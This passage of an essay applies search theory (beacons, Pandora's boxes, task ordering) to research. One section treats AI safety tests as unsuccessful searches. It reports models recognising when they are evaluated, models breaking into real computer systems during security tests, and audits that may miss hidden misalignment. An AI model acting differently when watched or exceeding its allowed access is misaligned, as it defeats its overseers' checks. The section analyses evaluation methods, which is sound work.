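A simplified version of the beacon search shows why it helps to work them out together. Suppose the beacons always survive or fail together, with an 80% chance of survival, and a ship passing within range detects a working beacon nine times in ten. The area's probability again starts at 50%, and falls to 22% after one silent pass.

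If a second ship passes and also hears nothing, the area's probability falls to 17%. Applying the first reduction again would give 7%, which is too low because a dead beacon is silent for every ship. The second pass is useful only if the beacons work and the first ship missed them. However many ships pass without hearing anything, the probability can't fall below one in six, because there was always a 20% chance that none of them could hear anything. Stone's team reduced a point's weight again for each track that came within range of it, so their main map probably lowered the weights too much where tracks overlapped.

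One silent pass is also evidence that the beacons are dead, raising the chance from 20% to 31%. Suppose that sonar then searches the whole of the other half of the area, with a 90% chance of finding the wreck if it is there, and finds nothing. The chance that the wreck is in the half the ships listened to rises from 22% to 74%, and the chance that the beacons are dead rises from 31% to 58%. Although the sonar does not test the beacons, its failure makes it more likely that the listening search failed because they were dead.

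### When the searcher is unsure of the light

A beacon that either works or is dead is a simple case of uncertainty. More often, the searcher knows only that the light is probably good, and is unsure how good. We can describe this by giving the detection rate $w$ a gamma distribution, a standard choice for an uncertain positive number, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and mean $\alpha/\beta$. For the same mean, a smaller $\alpha$ represents more uncertainty.

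The chance of finding a target that is there is then Koopman's exponential formula averaged over all the possible rates:

$$\int_0^\infty \left(1-e^{-wy}\right)\frac{\beta^\alpha w^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta w}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,dw \;=\; 1-\left(\frac{\beta}{\beta+y}\right)^{\alpha}$$

(Multiplying the gamma density by $e^{-wy}$ only changes $\beta$ to $\beta+y$ in the exponent, so the integral is easy.) The table compares a rate known to be 1 per hour with an uncertain rate that averages 1 per hour, with $\alpha=\beta=1$.

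| Hours of searching | Known rate | Uncertain rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 2 | 86% | 67% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 91% |

When the rate is uncertain, the returns start at the same level but fall faster. Even if the keys are there, an hour without finding them suggests that the light is worse than the man hoped. If they are there, his expected rate is $\alpha/(\beta+y)$, which halves in the first hour.

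After about two and a half hours the comparison reverses, and another minute of searching is worth more when the rate is uncertain. By then a searcher who knew the light was good would have nearly ruled the place out, while one who wasn't sure would still have a reason to keep looking.

This changes the man's plan in the lamp and park example. When he knew that the rate under the lamp was 1 per hour, he stayed there for 55 minutes before trying the park. If he is unsure of the rate in the way the table assumes, he should leave after 35 minutes. But he should spend more time there later, so that with 24 hours to search, his total under the lamp is about 3.4 hours rather than 3.0.

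### A bad approach or a hard problem

In research, several attempts may all fail because the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this situation mathematically. The solver wants a solution as soon as possible, and at any time he can come up with a new approach at a fixed cost. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and he can't tell which. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one succeeds at random, at a faster rate if the problem is easy than if it is hard. He doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard.

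If Wu's solver knew how hard the problem was, his best policy would be to work on one approach for a fixed time, drop it, pay for another and never go back. The man who tries the park does return to the lamp, because he has only two places to search and each failure in the park makes it more likely that the lamp is the right place. Wu's solver has no such reason to return, because he can always get a new approach that is as promising as the last one was when it was new.

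A solver who doesn't know how hard the problem is should return to approaches he has already tried. In Wu's example, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, an easy problem is solved twice as fast, and each approach has a 75% chance of being valid. The solver works on one approach for 1.06 units of time, then on another for the same time. He then divides his effort between the two until each has had about 1.13 units in total, and starts a third only after that.

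We can calculate his changing beliefs from Wu's numbers. After the first approach has failed for 1.06 units, he thinks there is a 41% chance that it is valid and a 60% chance that the problem is hard. After the second approach has failed for as long, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 69%. The chance that the first approach is valid also rises slightly, to 43%, because he now attributes its failure more to the difficulty of the problem and less to the approach itself.

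That isn't quite a reason to return to the first approach, because a valid approach to a hard problem also takes a long time to succeed. His expected rate of success falls by less than half a percent on the first approach but by about 7% on a new one, so for a while a new approach isn't worth starting. The more approaches he has tried, the longer he should work on all of them before starting another.

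Wu also proves that the solver should never stop coming up with new approaches if hard problems are solvable, even if he would never have started on a problem he knew was hard. If he works on his existing approaches for long enough, he becomes convinced that they are all flawed, and he can't learn how hard the problem is from working on a flawed approach. His estimate of the difficulty therefore gradually returns to what it was at the start, when the problem seemed worth attempting. In the numerical example, after five units of work on each of two approaches, the chance that the problem is hard is back down to 51%. But if hard problems are impossible to solve, he should stop after a limited number of approaches.

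The model assumes that all approaches look equally good at the start and that the solver never runs out of them. Wu suggests this fits drug screening, where chemists test thousands of compounds with little idea which will work. It fits alignment research less well, because research areas differ in how promising they look and how well lit they are. In the example, the solver also goes back to the first approach only briefly, for about 0.07 units on top of 1.06, so skipping this step probably wouldn't lose much. But the reasoning behind it seems sound for research generally. If researchers in a field drop an idea after a few years and then have no more luck with its replacements, they have some reason to think they judged it too harshly.

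Funding can make it harder to judge when to give up on an approach. Wu also models an investor who pays an entrepreneur with a share of any eventual success. The entrepreneur stays with each approach longer than is best for the two of them together, and tries too few new ones. Wu finds that the investor's best contract sometimes tolerates or even rewards early failure.

### Naming the place without finding the target

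Sometimes a searcher only needs to know where the target is. The man may be satisfied to know that his keys are in the park, since he can fetch them when it gets light. Search theorists call this a whereabouts search. The searcher succeeds if he finds the target or, failing that, correctly names its location. A military scout does this kind of search, because his job is to report where the enemy is.

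Tognetti published the first paper on the problem in 1968, and in 1971 Kadane solved it for searches made up of separate looks. Nakai (1988), in *Search Models with Continuous Effort Under Various Criteria*, obtained the same result for effort that the searcher can divide as finely as he likes. Suppose he has decided that he will name place $i$ if he finds nothing. He then goes wrong only if the target is in some other place and he missed it there, so his chance of success is

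$$1-\sum_{k\neq i}p_k\,e^{-w_k y_k}$$

The time he spends in place $i$ doesn't appear in this formula. If the target is there, he will be right whether he searches there or not, so he should divide all his time among the other places by the ordinary rule. To decide which place to name, he works out the best result for each choice of $i$ and names the place with the highest.

With a detection rate of 1 under the lamp and 0.1 in the park, and two hours to search, the man should spend both hours under the lamp and name the park if he finds nothing. He would then correctly identify where the keys are 97% of the time, compared with 35% if he searched the park and named the lamp when he found nothing. The drunkard's plan of searching only under the lamp is therefore a good way to learn where the keys are, even though it finds them only 17% of the time. It would be the better plan even if the keys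 were more likely to be under the lamp than in the park. With a 60% chance that they are under the lamp, searching there and otherwise naming the park succeeds 92% of the time, while searching the park and otherwise naming the lamp succeeds 67% of the time.

A failed ordinary search leaves the searcher with very different beliefs about where the target is than a whereabouts search, which skips one place and tries to rule out the rest. Nakai mentions a proof by Barker that the search most likely to find the target also leaves the searcher most uncertain if it fails. This is true at least when the target is equally easy to detect in every place. In Braga's example of four squares of sea, if the best search fails, the three searched squares end up equally likely to contain the target.

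Elimination works only if the list of places is complete. If the man might have left his keys at the bar, not finding them under the lamp doesn't help him choose between the bar and the park. If somebody may have picked them up, he could be very confident that they are in the park and be wrong. In research, there may be no solution in any of the places on the list.

How much an unsuccessful search shows also depends on how well the search method actually detects its target. The silence of the beacons was evidence against the area where the wreck was later found.

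### Safety tests that find nothing

A company that tests an AI model for dangerous tendencies and finds none has made an unsuccessful search. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the tests were to catch such a tendency. Suppose there was a 10% chance that a model had hidden misalignment, meaning aims its developers didn't intend and didn't know about. If the tests would catch this nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would catch it half the time, the chance falls only to about 5%, and if they would catch it one time in ten, to about 9%.

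In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the AI company Anthropic argues that it is very unlikely that any of its Claude models is severely misaligned throughout without the company knowing. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the current ones. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, the company raised its overall rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

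METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the reviewers' best guess is that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or its alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

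Stone's team had the same kind of doubt about the beacons. If Anthropic's methods would have produced a reassuring result whether or not the risk was low, the result should hardly change anyone's mind. The review is also limited evidence, because Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

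Stone's team could look up how often beacons had survived earlier crashes, but nobody has a comparable figure for alignment tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests.

Running more tests won't help much if the same fault affects all of them. One possible fault is that models can often tell when they are being tested. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, internal signs of this awareness were connected to something the model chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's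 behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, it is hard to say how much to discount a clean audit.

Searches of past records raise the same questions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had mistakenly left out of the scan. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

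The wider scan is much better evidence, partly because it found all four known incidents. A scan that caught such incidents only half the time would find all four once in sixteen tries. But all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and the scan began by looking for signs of internet access, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on that model and said that several weeks of public use without a major incident had raised its confidence. The January break-in doesn't contradict this, because it happened during testing rather than public use. But it went unnoticed for about seven months, which suggests that a lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence than it seems.

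METR's reasoning in October has something in common with the map that assumed the beacons were dead. It rests mainly on what the models can't do, so it would still hold if the alignment tests had no chance of catching anything. The reasoning gets weaker as models become more capable, and estimates of capability also depend on tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

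## When some finds are worth more than others

In the searches discussed so far, the target has nearly always been worth the same wherever the searcher found it. Research results vary more in value. One research area might offer a modest improvement that is almost certain to work, while another offers a small chance of something far more valuable. A searcher who considers only probability times detectability treats both results as equally valuable.

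### Pandora's boxes

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman 1979) gives the standard model of search among unequal rewards. In it, Pandora has several closed boxes. She knows the possible rewards in each box and how likely each reward is, but not which one the box holds. She also knows what each box costs to open. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and can stop whenever she likes. She pays for every box she opens but keeps only the best reward.

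Weitzman's example is a research department that wants a cheaper way to make some product. It could develop two technologies, alpha and omega, and would use only one of them even if both worked. The interest rate is 10% per period, so later savings are worth less today.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise nothing |
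| Value if it is the only project | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and its average saving is 77.5 against omega's 48. Weitzman guessed that most economists or engineers would develop it first, but the department should start with omega. If omega works, the department stops, and if it fails, the department develops alpha. This plan is worth

$$-20 + \frac{1}{1.1^2}\left[0.2 \times 240 + 0.8 \times 55.5\right] \approx 56.3$$

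Suppose the department starts with alpha instead. If alpha saves 100, the department should stop, because going on to omega would leave it with 85.8 on average. If alpha saves 55, omega is just worth trying, because it raises the average from 55 to 56.0. The plan is worth 55.9.

The difference is less than 1%, so starting with alpha would be a small mistake. Alpha is still the more valuable project, since the department would have only 19.7 without it and 55.5 without omega, but the more valuable project isn't always the one to develop first.

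### Why the long shot comes first

The reason is easier to see if we ignore interest. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, work the example this way and find that starting with omega is worth 78 and starting with alpha is worth 75. A department that starts with alpha always ends up paying for both projects, because even if alpha saves 100, omega has a 20% chance of adding another 140, or 28 on average, for a cost of 20. A department that starts with omega avoids alpha's cost of 15 one time in five, which saves it 3 on average.

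With more boxes, comparing every possible plan would take far too long. Weitzman showed that Pandora can instead give each box a single number, its *reservation price*. Imagine that she already has a sure reward of $z$ and there is only one closed box. If $z$ is small she should open the box, and if $z$ is large she shouldn't bother. The reservation price is the $z$ at which she is indifferent. Without interest, it solves

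$$c = E\left[\max(x - z,\, 0)\right]$$

where $c$ is the cost of opening the box and $x$ is the reward inside. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box would improve on the sure reward. For alpha, $15 = 0.5\,(100 - z)$, so $z$ is 70. For omega, $20 = 0.2\,(240 - z)$, so $z$ is 140.

With interest, opening the box also delays the sure reward. If a reward received when the project ends is worth a fraction $\beta$ of the same reward today, the condition becomes

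$$c = \beta\,E\left[\max(x - z,\, 0)\right] - (1-\beta)\,z$$

In the original example this lowers the reservation prices to about 55.8 for alpha and 58.0 for omega. They are now close together, and the order makes little difference.

Weitzman's solution, which he called Pandora's Rule, has two parts:

- **Selection:** if she opens another box, it should be the closed box with the highest reservation price.
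- **Stopping:** she should stop when the best reward she has found is higher than the reservation price of every closed box.

Rewards below the reservation price have no effect on it. Pandora can always open a box later, so the only reason to open it now is that she might find something good enough to end the search. If alpha's worse result were 0 instead of 55, its reservation price without interest would still be 70, although the best plan would be worth only 56 instead of 78. But if alpha's 50% chance of 100 were replaced by a 25% chance of 200 and a 25% chance of nothing, its average would stay the same and its reservation price would double to 140.

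Beyhaghi and Cai describe a later proof of the rule, by Kleinberg and colleagues. We can picture it with an investor who pays to open each box. In return, if Pandora keeps a reward above the reservation price of its box, the investor takes the excess. By the definition of the reservation price, the investor breaks even on average if Pandora always keeps such rewards, and loses money if she sometimes passes one up. Pandora therefore can't do better alone than with the investor.

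With the investor she pays nothing, but the most she can get from any box is its reservation price. Her average can't be higher than the average of the best of these capped rewards. Pandora's Rule reaches this limit, because she takes any reward above its box's reservation price at once, and no box she leaves closed could give her a higher capped reward. In the example without interest, omega's capped reward is 140 or nothing and alpha's is 70 or 55, so the limit is

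$$0.2 \times 140 + 0.8\,(0.5 \times 70 + 0.5 \times 55) = 78$$

### A safe box and a long shot

Many projects either succeed or fail. If a box contains a prize $R$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, the condition without interest is $c = p\,(R - z)$, and so

$$z = R - \frac{c}{p} = \frac{pR - c}{p}$$

When every prize is the same, the box with the highest reservation price is the one with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. This is the search index again. (The places where the keys might be aren't independent as Pandora's boxes are, but a failed search of one leaves the ranking of the others unchanged.)

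When the prizes differ, the order can reverse. The numerator in the second form of the formula is the expected net gain. If two boxes have the same expected net gain, Pandora should first open the one less likely to succeed.

| | Safe box | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | 20 | 200 |
| Chance of success | 90% | 10% |
| Cost | 8 | 10 |
| Expected net gain | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of success per unit of cost | 0.11 | 0.01 |
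| Reservation price | 11.1 | 100 |

The safe box is the well-lit one. For the same cost, Pandora is about eleven times as likely to find something there, but she should still open the long shot first. Opening the safe box only if the long shot fails is worth 19 on average. Opening the safe box first and then the long shot, whatever the safe box held, is worth 18.2. The first plan is better because one time in ten the long shot succeeds and she doesn't have to pay for the safe box.

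She does much worse if she opens the safe box first, goes home if it holds the 20, and tries the long shot only if it is empty. That plan is worth 11. Starting in the light loses her about 4% of what she could have had, while stopping when she finds something there loses her about 42%.

Whether a long shot is worth trying depends heavily on its probability of success, which is often hard to estimate. With the numbers in the table, Pandora should open the long shot first if its chance of success is above about 5.3%, but she shouldn't open it at all if the chance is below 5%. The safe box would still be worth opening if its chance of success were half what she thought. In research, an enthusiast can easily mistake a 4% chance for a 10% chance, and would then spend 10 for an expected return of 8.

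### What the searcher already has

Weitzman also gave Pandora a *fallback reward*, which she can collect if she opens no boxes or finds nothing better. A find is worth only what it adds to this fallback. For someone looking for a new job while employed, the fallback is their current wage.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, give an example in which Pandora already has a reward of 10. One closed box has a 50% chance of containing 14, another has a 20% chance of containing 18, and each costs 1 to open. She should open a box even though the two would be worth only 6 and 2.6 on their own, because she can keep the 10 if she finds nothing better. If she opens the first box and then stops, she has 11 on average, and with the second she has 10.6.

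She can do better still by opening the second box if the first disappoints her. The reservation prices are 12 for the box with the 14 and 13 for the box with the 18. Starting with the 18 is worth 11.4, and starting with the 14 is worth 11.3. The 14 would be better if she could open only one box.

The fallback rules out every box whose reservation price is below it, but it doesn't change the reservation prices or the order of the remaining boxes. Suppose Pandora had a fallback of 12 in the earlier comparison of a safe box and a long shot. The safe box would have a 90% chance of adding 8, or 7.2 on average, which is less than the cost of opening it. The long shot would have a 10% chance of adding 188, or 18.8 on average, which is more than its cost of 10. She should open the long shot and keep her 12 if it fails.

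So a searcher with a good fallback has less reason to look for modest finds, even nearly certain ones. In research, the fallback includes whatever other people would have found anyway.

### What the rule assumes

Weitzman warned that the rule depends more on the model's simplifying assumptions than one might expect. One is that the boxes are independent, so Pandora learns nothing about the others by opening one. This assumption and several others are doubtful for research.

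**Only the best find counts.** This assumption fits two ways of making the same product, but researchers can often use several results together. Olszewski and Weber (2015), in *A more general Pandora's rule?*, consider a student who takes courses to choose a major and benefits from each one. They prove that, under some fairly natural conditions, the rule works for all costs and rewards only if her total benefit is the sum of a separate benefit from each course and an extra benefit from the best one.

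They also solve a case that may be closer to a research field, in which the prizes are identical but each additional one adds less value than the last. Pandora should open the boxes in order of $c/p$, lowest first, and stop when the next box's $c/p$ equals or exceeds the value of one more prize.

**The standard Pandora's box model assumes the searcher knows the odds.** *Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2025) studies a searcher who knows nothing about them. She tries to minimize her greatest possible regret, which is the gap between what she gets and what she would have got had she known what was in every box. In the worst case, there is at most one prize. Her best plan is to sort the boxes into groups with similar costs, start with the lowest-cost group, and open the boxes within each group in random order.

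If there are many boxes and they all take nearly the same effort to open, she will almost never start, even though one of them certainly holds a prize in the worst case she is guarding against. The reason is that she has no idea where to begin. Few researchers know this little about their options, and those with even rough estimates would do better to use them.

**The searcher opens one box at a time.** A firm racing its competitors may instead have to start several projects at once. *Simultaneous Search* (Chade and Smith, 2006) shows that no simple index solves this problem. When every box costs the same, the searcher should first pick the best single box, then keep adding whichever box improves the set most until another would add less than it costs.

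One of Chade and Smith's examples, scaled up and with an added cost of 5 per box, shows how choosing boxes in advance differs from opening them one at a time. One box has a 10% chance of containing 100, another has a 90% chance of containing 50, and a third is certain to contain 48. Their reservation prices are 50, 44.4 and 43, so a searcher who can open them one at a time should start with the 100 and try the 50 if the first is empty. If she has to choose all her boxes in advance, she should pick the 100 and the certain 48, because the 50 would improve on the 48 by only 2. Chade and Smith prove that a searcher who must choose in advance should in general be less ambitious than one who can wait for each result.

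The case for starting with a long shot assumes that there will be time to try something else if it fails. If Weitzman's research department has time for only one project, it should choose alpha, which is worth 55.5 on its own, compared with 19.7 for omega.

Deadlines that differ between boxes can do more damage, as they did in the search for the swimmer and the raft. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two boxes, each with a small chance of a large prize. Suppose each box has a 1% chance of containing 100, and otherwise the first contains 1 and the second contains nothing. Each costs about 0.99 to open, and Pandora can open the first box only in the first round. The reservation prices are 1 for the first box and 1.01 for the second.

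If she follows the rule, she opens the second box, loses her chance at the first, and gains about 0.01 on average. If she opens the first box and takes whatever is in it, she gains 1, about a hundred times as much. A larger and rarer prize would make the ratio greater.

Qin and colleagues also found a fairly simple method that always achieves at least half of the best possible result when boxes have deadlines. *Pandora's Box Problem Over Time* (Amanatidis, Fusco and colleagues, 2024) studies a more general problem, in which costs and rewards can also change while Pandora searches. It shows that finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

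### The Gittins index

The reservation price is an example of a *Gittins index*, named after the mathematician John Gittins, who worked on the multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines without knowing how well each one pays. Each play earns some money and gives information about that machine. The index of a machine is the sure payment that would leave the gambler indifferent between taking it and continuing to play. Gittins proved that the gambler should always play the machine with the highest index if the machines are independent and future winnings are discounted at a constant rate.

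Scully and Terenin describe the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. The same method applies to a queue of jobs of known length. If the aim is a short average wait, jobs with less work left have a higher index, so the server should always work on the job closest to completion.

Olszewski and Weber use Gittins's result to prove Pandora's Rule. They compare the problem to a game of golf with several balls, which ends when the player sinks any one of them. Opening a box is like hitting a ball closer to the hole, and taking its reward is like sinking the ball. Each ball can have its own index because the player moves one ball at a time and the others stay where they are.

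The wider theory also covers a case that Weitzman thought very hard to model well, in which a researcher pays for a project in stages and can drop it if early results are poor. Suppose the long shot with a prize of 200 starts with a pilot study that costs 2. Four projects in five fail the pilot, and those that pass have a 50% chance of success after a further cost of 8. The overall chance of success is still 10%, and a completed project still costs 10. But most failures now cost only 2, so the average cost falls to 3.6 and the reservation price rises from 100 to 164. The overall chance of success must be above 5% for Pandora to start the one-stage version, but only above 1.8% for the two-stage version if the pilot still passes one project in five.

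For some problems an index gives a good plan but not the best one. If Pandora may take a box without opening it, as an engineer might adopt a method without testing it, finding the best plan is NP-hard. But Beyhaghi and Cai report that she can always get at least 80% of the best possible result by deciding in advance which boxes she would take unopened and which she would inspect first.

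## When every part of the problem must be solved

Pandora can stop once she opens a box she is happy with, and the man can stop once he has searched the right place. The places in an ordinary search are *alternatives*, so one success is enough. Many projects instead have *joint requirements*, which must all be met. A proof that relies on four lemmas fails if any of them is false, and a new drug has to be both safe and effective.

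With joint requirements, it often pays to start with the part most likely to fail.

### The same two tasks in opposite orders

Suppose a team has two tasks. Task A takes 1 unit of effort and has a 90% chance of success. Task B takes 2 units and has a 20% chance. The results are independent, and the team learns whether a task succeeded only after spending the full effort on it.

If A and B are alternatives, the team stops at its first success. Starting with A takes 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 units of effort on average, and starting with B takes 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, so the team should start with A.

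If the team needs to solve both problems, it stops at its first failure, because the project can no longer succeed. Starting with A now has an expected cost of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and starting with B has an expected cost of 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. The team should start with B, even though B costs twice as much, because four times in five B will fail and the team will spend nothing on A.

The order of the tasks doesn't affect the team's chance of success, which is 92% if either task is enough and 18% if both are needed. It affects only how much the team spends before it knows whether it has succeeded.

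For any number of tasks, each with cost $c$ and chance of success $p$, the team should try alternatives in increasing order of $c/p$, the reciprocal of the search index. It should try joint requirements in increasing order of $c/(1-p)$.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over chance of success, $c/p$ | 1.1 | 10 |
| Cost over chance of failure, $c/(1-p)$ | 10 | 2.5 |

To prove it, take any order in which task $a$ comes immediately before task $b$, and swap them. The team reaches the pair with the same probability as before. It also goes on past the pair with the same probability, since that takes two failures if the tasks are alternatives and two successes if it needs both. The swap therefore changes only what the team spends on $a$ and $b$ themselves. For alternatives, $a$ should go first if

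$$c_a + (1-p_a)\,c_b < c_b + (1-p_b)\,c_a, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \frac{c_a}{p_a} < \frac{c_b}{p_b}$$

and for joint requirements if

$$c_a + p_a\,c_b < c_b + p_b\,c_a, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \frac{c_a}{1-p_a} < \frac{c_b}{1-p_b}$$

Any order that breaks the rule has at least one neighbouring pair the wrong way round. Swapping that pair lowers the cost, and repeating this eventually produces the rule's order.

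Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues (2021), in *Time-critical testing and search problems*, credit the rule for joint requirements to three 1960s papers, one by Kadane, that reached it independently in different contexts. They also point out that the two cases are the same problem with success and failure exchanged. A team that needs every part to work is in effect searching for a part with a fatal flaw, and $1-p$ is the chance that a given part has one.

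Needing few resources is a reason to do a task early, whether one success is enough or every task must succeed. A high chance of success is a reason to do a task early in the first case but late in the second.

### Mixed cases and fixed sequences

Some projects need only a certain number of their parts to succeed. Add a task C to the example, with a cost of 1 and a 50% chance of success, and suppose the team needs any two of the three tasks to succeed. It should start with C, whose chance of success is between those of A and B. If C succeeds, the team needs only one of A and B and should try A next. If C fails, it needs both and should try B next. This plan costs 2.7 on average, compared with 3.0 for the best plan that starts with A and 3.4 for the best that starts with B.

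*Sequential testing problem*, a review by Ünlüyurt (2025), gives a general solution for a project that needs $k$ of its $n$ parts. The team ranks the tasks once by $c/p$ and once by $c/(1-p)$. Its next task should be among the first $k$ in the $c/p$ ranking and also among the first $n-k+1$ in the $c/(1-p)$ ranking. (The review swaps the two rankings, which must be a slip, because a team that needed both A and B would then start with A.) At least one task always qualifies, because the two shortlists have $n+1$ entries in total and there are only $n$ tasks.

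The team may also have to do some tasks before others. Kadane and Simon (1977), in *Optimal Strategies for a Class of Constrained Sequential Problems*, solved this for two problems at once: the search for a single hidden object, and a series of independent attempts. The chance of success is different in the two. If the object can be in only one box, the chances for different boxes add up, while independent attempts can both succeed. An earlier version of the paper, Kadane and Simon's *Optimal Detection Search*, covers both with one formula. If $G(a)$ is the chance that plan $a$ succeeds, then the chance for plan $a$ followed by plan $b$ is

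$$G(ab) = G(a) + \left[1 + m\,G(a)\right]G(b)$$

with $m = 0$ for the hidden object and $m = -1$ for independent attempts. The same ordering rule is optimal for either value of $m$, and it extends to joint requirements if we read a success as the discovery of a flaw.

When some tasks have to precede others, the rule applies to whole blocks of tasks. Suppose B has two steps, each with a cost of 1. The team first builds a tool, which always works, and then makes the attempt, which succeeds 20% of the time. Ranked by itself, building the tool would come last, because it can't fail and so can't reveal a flaw. A team that compares only the tasks it could start today would begin with A and spend 2.8 on average. But the tool and the attempt together cost 2 and fail 80% of the time, so the block's ratio is 2.5, compared with 10 for A. The team should build the tool first, make the attempt, and do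 A only if the attempt succeeds.

Finding the best order is easy when the constraints have a simple branching shape. Ünlüyurt reports that it is NP-complete when the constraints are arbitrary or the results aren't independent, even if the project simply needs every part.

A deadline can make the easy first step surprisingly expensive. In an example from Agnetis and colleagues, a team has three tasks and two periods, and can do at most two tasks in one period. With one choice of numbers, the tasks are:

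- a free task with a 99% chance of success
- a task that costs 1 and has a 1% chance
- a task that costs 100 and has a 99% chance

If the team does the free task alone in the first period, it has to do the other two together in the second, and it spends about 100 on average. If it starts with the task that will probably fail, it spends 2.

### How to divide the effort

The ordering rule assumes that the team does one task at a time. A research field has many people working at once and has to decide how many to put on each part.

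Suppose the man knows that his keys are somewhere under the lamp and his wallet is somewhere in the park, with detection rates of 1 and 0.1 per hour as before. His friends offer him ten hours of searching in total, but he has to fix in advance how much of it each place gets. He wants to maximise the chance of finding both:

$$\left(1-e^{-w_1y_1}\right)\left(1-e^{-w_2y_2}\right)$$

A little more time in place $i$ raises this chance, in proportion, at the rate $w_i/(e^{w_iy_i}-1)$. In the best division this rate is the same in both places, and calling it $\mu$ gives

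$$y_i = \frac{1}{w_i}\ln\left(1+\frac{w_i}{\mu}\right)$$

| Hours under the lamp | Hours in the park | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 39% |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 9 | 38% |

This differs from Koopman's rule for a single target. Every place gets some time, because a project with one part untouched is certain to fail. The darker place always gets more time than the brighter one, however short the search. If the man has only half an hour to look for a single set of keys, he should spend all of it under the lamp. If he needs the wallet too, he should spend slightly more than half of that time in the park.

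Doubts about whether a part is possible don't change the best division of time either. If there is a 50% chance that somebody has stolen the wallet, the chance of finding both items halves in every row of the table, so 2.5 and 7.5 hours are still best. Pessimism about the hard part may justify abandoning the whole project, but not staying on it to work on something easier.

A searcher who can change places as soon as he finds the first item does better. He has a 59% chance of finding both within ten hours, wherever he starts. A research field has some of this flexibility, but people trained for one area can't always move to another.

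### Steinhardt's method for research projects

Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, applied similar reasoning to everyday research in mathematics and machine learning. Steinhardt used to do the parts of a project from easiest to hardest, which is tempting because it gives a sense of progress. Often the last part turned out to be impossible. Steinhardt couldn't simply swap in another hard part, and had to rethink the whole plan and throw away most of the easy work.

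Steinhardt's principle is to do first whatever gives the most information per unit of time. Going from hardest to easiest doesn't quite achieve this, because "hard" can mean slow or risky. A long calculation of a familiar kind is slow but fairly safe. Suppose it takes twelve hours and has a 90% chance of success, while an unfamiliar step takes two hours and has a 65% chance. The unfamiliar step should come first, because if it fails, there is no need to spend twelve hours on the calculation.

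One way to measure this is the *expected time saved*. Suppose an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. If the easy task goes first, it fails one time in ten and saves the 240 minutes the hard one would have taken, an average of 24 minutes. If the hard task goes first, it fails six times in ten and saves 30 minutes, an average of 18. The easy task should go first, and $c/(1-p)$ gives the same order, since it is 300 for the easy task and 400 for the hard one. If the hard task took only 2 hours, it should go first.

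This assumes that a task reveals its failure only at the end. Steinhardt's other measure, the *failure rate*, assumes that a fatal problem is equally likely to turn up in any minute of work that has gone well so far. The chance of getting through a task of length $T$ without one is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this equal to $p$ gives the formula that Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time*, a guide to the method, uses for the same example:

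$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(1/p)}{T}$$

The easy task has a rate of 0.21 per hour and the hard one 0.23, so now the hard task should go first.

The answer changes because a hard task that fails halfway takes only half its time. If failures turn up as the work goes on, the average time spent on a task is $(1-p)/\lambda$, which for the hard task is about 2.6 hours instead of 4. Dividing that by the chance of failure, $1-p$, leaves $1/\lambda$. Ranking tasks by failure rate is therefore the rule for joint requirements, with the average time spent on a task in place of the full time needed to finish it.

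The order matters little in this example. The wrong order wastes 6 minutes out of about 4 hours if failures appear only at the end, and less than 2 minutes if they appear along the way. Steinhardt concedes that both assumptions about failures are somewhat wrong and that the probabilities are mostly guesses.

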